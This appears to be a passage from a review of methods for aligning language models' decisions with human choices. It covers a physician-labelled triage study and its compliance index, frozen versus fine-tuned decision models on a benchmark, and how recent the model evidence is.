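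The triage results alone would have given good reason to expect Kaleido to win again. Testing on four base models therefore doesn't replace testing on the decisions the user cares about.

### An index of how well a model takes instruction

In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) compared models rather than methods, giving three models the same examples and measuring how much each one changed.

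The task was to decide which of two patients a doctor should see first. GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions, and Kohane, a physician, chose between the patients in 200 random pairs. His choices were treated as correct. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced then decided the same pairs three times, first without help and later with 100 other pairs and Kohane's choices for them in the prompt.

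Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching decisions and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each patient in a pair is equally likely to be the right choice, a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to 58.5% matching decisions.

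The Alignment Compliance Index (ACI) adds up two changes:

$$\text{ACI} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) + \lambda\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

$C$ is the average agreement with the physician, and $P$ is the average agreement between repeated runs of the same model. Kohane set $\lambda$ to 1, so consistency counts as much as agreement with the physician.

In a second task, the patients came from three groups of increasing severity, and the rule was to see the more severe case first. The models decided 20 pairs before and after seeing 81 examples. Kohane then repeated this task with one change to the rule, giving priority to anyone with eye pain. The table shows agreement with the physician before and after the examples, followed by the ACI.

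| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mixed pairs | 0.17 → 0.26 (0.42) | 0.17 → 0.05 (−0.37) | 0.23 → 0.14 (−0.34) |
| 20 pairs, by severity | 0.60 → 0.83 (0.31) | 1.00 → 1.00 (0.00) | 0.41 → 0.44 (−0.05) |
| 20 pairs, eye pain first | 0.25 → 0.17 (−0.48) | 0.31 → 0.31 (0.00) | 0.02 → 0.08 (0.17) |

On the mixed pairs, Gemini agreed most with the physician before the examples, and GPT-4o agreed most afterwards. The examples helped GPT-4o and made the other two models worse. On the severity task, GPT-4o had the highest index and Gemini the lowest, and the eye-pain rule exactly reversed that order.

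These rankings are fragile. With 20 pairs, one changed decision moves kappa by about 0.1. Before the models were given any examples, kappa between repeated runs on the mixed pairs was only 0.26 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude and −0.14 for GPT-4o, so there was little stable preference to align. Kohane warns against using the results to rank the three models for triage.

The index can also mislead. GPT-4o got the highest value, 1.07, after Kohane told it to decide by the years of healthy life each patient stood to gain. Its agreement with the physician fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its three runs became identical, and the gain in consistency outweighed the loss in agreement. Claude scored perfectly on the severity task but got an index of 0 because it had no room to improve. Anyone using the index should report its two parts separately, along with the level of agreement reached.

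The uneven effect of examples fits the kidney results, where giving models 20 of a person's choices as examples helped some and hurt others. Examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on kidneys, although they helped it elsewhere.

### Frozen against fine-tuned decision models

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) holds the base model fixed to test whether training is worth the effort. It studies open imitations of Jev, a proprietary model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The benchmark for such models, JevBench, has 231 public questions with correct answers, so it tests whether a model decides correctly, not whether it follows a person's values.

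Two of the imitations use the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B. SemIf, which leaves the parameters frozen and reads the probabilities of the option letters, scored 80.5%. The fine-tuned reflex 4B scored 79.7%, a difference of two questions.

Li and Wagle's versions of Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.4% when frozen, 80.1% with all parameters trained and 84.0% with a LoRA adapter. The LoRA version got only six more questions right than the frozen one, a difference that could easily be chance.

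The gains from training were clearer on tasks that resembled the training data. On one such task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, training all parameters raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's from 22.2% to 60.5%. Training removed about half of the small model's errors but only a fifth of the larger model's, so the small model's greater room to improve does not fully explain its larger gain.

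When Li and Wagle trained the larger model only on sorting messages by intent, it started to answer "yes" too often, and its JevBench score fell to 74.9%. Adding reasoning questions and long documents to the training data recovered most of the loss. Similarly, the selfish model in the economic games learned habits from its training examples that the formula did not support.

Reasoning helped more than any form of training. Li and Wagle let the frozen model think before answering, up to a fixed token limit. Limits of 256 tokens or fewer made no significant difference because the model spent them restating the task. With a limit of 4,096, it scored 94.8%, about the same as the 94.4% that the far larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored without written reasoning. But reasoning is especially well suited to questions with a correct answer, and the gain could be much smaller on a question of values.

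### How old the evidence is

None of these comparisons includes the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Weighted voting became known through results on Llama 2, Falcon and the first Mistral 7B, all from 2023. DecisionFlow, comparative regression and most of the survey adapters use models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3 family. The newest models in the kidney and insurance studies are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025. GPT-5 only matched GPT-4 on the insurance questions, so a newer model does not always change the result.

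Researchers have fine-tuned some 2026 models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but these are small open models. No one knows how much an adapter would add to a leading model of late 2026.

The emergency triage study by Yamin and colleagues tested the most recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4. All of them were good at telling emergencies from other cases, giving a random emergency a higher probability of being one than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. They differed mainly in how likely an emergency had to be before they sent the patient to hospital, which is a matter of priorities.

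Stating those priorities in the prompt moved all three families in the right direction, but it didn't move the Claude models far enough, so model family still matters even among recent models.

Yamin and colleagues suggest a way around this, in which a hospital asks the model only for the probability of an emergency and applies its own cutoff. The hospital has to choose that cutoff using cases its doctors have reviewed, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that emergencies did not occur in 30% of the patients given a 30% probability. Like comparative regression, this method makes the choice by applying a fixed rule to the model's judgement. Yamin and colleagues did not compare it with voting, retrieved examples or fine-tuning, so the order of those methods on current models remains untested.
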